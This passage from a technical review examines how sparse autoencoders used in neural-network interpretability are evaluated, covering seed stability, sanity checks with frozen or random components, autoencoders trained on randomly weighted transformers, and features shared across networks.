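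Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found the same problem in large image networks. They trained each method four times with different random starts and measured stability by the average cosine between paired directions. For DINOv2, with 2,000 directions, the results included:

| Method | Variation in activations explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Older autoencoder with a penalty on activity | 83.9% | 0.71 |
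| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Convex NMF, a classical method without an autoencoder | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 to mean that, to a first approximation, half the directions recur and half are new. The average alone doesn't establish this, because it would be the same if every pair had a cosine of 0.5. Paulo and Belrose found two modes in language models, which makes their interpretation plausible, but the 42% Paulo and Belrose report is a share of latents and the 0.54 is an average cosine, so the numbers aren't comparable.

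The archetypal autoencoder gets its stability by restricting each latent's direction. Fel and colleagues first summarised the network's activations with 32,000 typical points, then required each direction to be a weighted average of these points, with positive weights that add up to 1. The relaxed version also allows a small deviation from this average. The restriction keeps latents close to directions that real images produce, and it barely reduces accuracy.

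But some of the stability may come from starting the runs with the same directions. In the published outline of the code, each latent begins at one of the typical points, so two runs that use the same points begin with the same directions. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders. Another team had matched latents between neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope, but all of its autoencoders had started from the same random seed.

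High stability isn't enough, since a method that returned the same 2,000 arbitrary directions every time would score a perfect 1. Fel and colleagues therefore ran two other tests. In the first, they looked for the directions that a classifier's last layer uses for its categories. For one vision transformer and 32,000 latents, the average cosine between each category's direction and the nearest latent was 0.29 with a TopK autoencoder and up to 0.50 with an archetypal one. In the second, they made collages of four objects and checked whether a single latent showed that an object was present. Accuracy for DINOv2 rose from 81% to 94%, where always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time because there were twenty possible objects. These results are better evidence for the archetypal latents than their stability is, because the tests compare the latents with something known independently.

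Better initialization can also help an ordinary autoencoder. In notes from October 2025, Anthropic reported initializing latents near randomly chosen activation vectors from a language model. In its largest test, this reduced the number of active latents by about 17% and the error by about 4%. Anthropic did not test whether the latents also became more stable.

### Autoencoders with random parts

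If an autoencoder scores well because it has found a network's features, it should score much worse when it isn't allowed to look for them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried three such restrictions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions used to rebuild activations stay at their random starting values, but the autoencoder learns when each latent is active.
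- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which means staying within 37° of it.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that decide when a latent is active stay random, and the autoencoder learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

They trained the autoencoders on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, of which about 160 were active at a time. One test picked the single latent that best separated two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews. Another used latents to edit a fact, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language. The editing score is the average of two parts, success in changing the chosen fact and success in leaving others alone. For one common type of autoencoder, the results were:

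| Version | Variation explained | Separating texts | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Guessing, or editing nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row follows from how the scores work. Korznikov and colleagues give 0.50 as the score for guessing, and an edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first part of the editing test and 1 on the second. They also scored how well verbal descriptions predicted when latents were active, and the soft-frozen version got 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

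The paper's conclusion that these tests can't certify that an autoencoder has found meaningful features is sound, but some of the gaps are larger than they look. On editing, the frozen decoder's score of 0.55 is only 0.05 above doing nothing, while full training scores 0.22 above. Across three layers of two models, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on separating texts and in 20 of 30 on editing.

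The restrictions also leave the directions more freedom than "random" suggests. In the 2,304 dimensions of this layer, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. It can therefore move a long way towards a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of being within 37° of a given feature, but this rules out only a close match. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a direction at right angles to the start. Under that limit, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the score for separating texts to 0.64.

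Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, and the encoder determines the function from inputs to numbers. The latents of a frozen decoder are therefore learned candidate features with random output directions, so good descriptions of when they fire are unsurprising. Freezing the encoder is a harder test for features understood as functions, and it gave much worse descriptions, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7. These latents could still separate texts fairly well, probably because the test picks the best of tens of thousands and some will fit by chance.

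In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They counted a direction as found if a latent matched it with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the directions (one found 3). The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the other types found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common features, although all four explained 71% of the variation. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even if its latents don't match the true features.

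The researchers also compared trained autoencoders with completely random ones on the image network CLIP by inspecting photographs that activated their latents. Some trained latents in two layers showed clearer concepts, but many in two other layers were ambiguous. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict against the method.

### Networks with random weights

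The last change is to replace the trained network with one that has random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a latent found in it can't represent anything that training produced. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions that had random weights. They also ran a control in which every occurrence of a word, such as "coffee", got a new random vector.

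To score a latent, a language model described it and then judged, from the description, whether marked words in new texts were the ones that activated it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. The control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for the trained and random versions.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure comes from the text. Suppose an input vector is a sparse sum of features, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into

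$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions change, but the sparse list $z$ is the same, so an autoencoder can still find it. "Coffee" always enters the random network as the same vector, so it produces a recognisable trace in later layers. The control removes this regularity. In small experiments, random layers with ReLUs also seemed to make their inputs sparser, so some of the structure might come from the network's design. Heap and colleagues do not determine which cause matters more.

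A latent from a random network can thus track a property of the input, such as whether the current word is "coffee". The activations carry that information, so the latent need not be an artefact of the autoencoder. Changing the latent could even change the random network's output, because even a useless output depends on the activations. But the latent can't be evidence of a learned computation. In an image network, the nearest equivalent might be a latent for redness, which random weights could pass on from the pixels. A detector for dogs' heads in any pose would be much harder to explain this way.

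Heap and colleagues found such a difference when they measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different words. In random models, latents tended to respond to only one or a few words. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, which would be expected if latents there represented more abstract properties. The usual scores didn't show this difference, because a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe correctly, for example as "fires on the word coffee".

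Scores for trained and random models overlapped less in the smallest models, and earlier work by Trenton Bricken and others found that scores clearly separated the two in models with a single layer. Adam Karvonen and others found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think language may be a special case, because a useful concept in text often corresponds to a rare word, while a useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. They state that they are not claiming autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models.

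Matched neurons do better on this control, since Dravid and colleagues found few matches between untrained networks. Random weights can preserve information about an image, but they mix it differently in each network, so there is little reason to expect single neurons to match.

### Shared causes and one-off features

Networks can develop the same features because they trained on the same images. Most of the networks in *Rosetta Neurons* had trained on ImageNet. Suppose a photographer's stamp appeared on most of ImageNet's pictures of horses. Many networks would probably develop a neuron for the stamp, and a search for matching neurons would find it. The neuron would be real in each network and might well affect its answers, but it would be wrong to conclude that any good horse detector needs it. Testing a network trained on other photographs would show this, so the low-level features that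 recurred with Places365 are more informative than another match within ImageNet. Similarly, when convolutional networks and vision transformers share a feature, a shared design is less likely to be the explanation.

Analyses can agree because they share a flaw. The sparsity penalty that causes absorption applies in every run, so a "dog" latent that doesn't activate on greyhounds could appear repeatedly and still be an artefact. Repeating a method with a new random seed detects accidents of training but not systematic errors, which a method with different assumptions is more likely to expose.

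A feature can be real even if it appears in only one network. Someone could secretly train an image classifier to label any photograph with a small yellow square as a frog. That network would detect the square and act on it, even though no other network did, and a safety inspector would want to know. Nakkiran's adversarial examples also exploited something peculiar to one network, since they almost never fooled a newly trained one. The definition by large networks deliberately excludes such quirks because it describes what networks in general come to represent, so it is the wrong definition for explaining the behaviour of a particular network.

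Intervening on the latents that appear in only one autoencoder would therefore be more informative than training a tenth autoencoder from another random start. Paulo and Belrose compared how well verbal descriptions fit the shared and unshared latents, but they did not compare how suppressing each kind changes the model's output.
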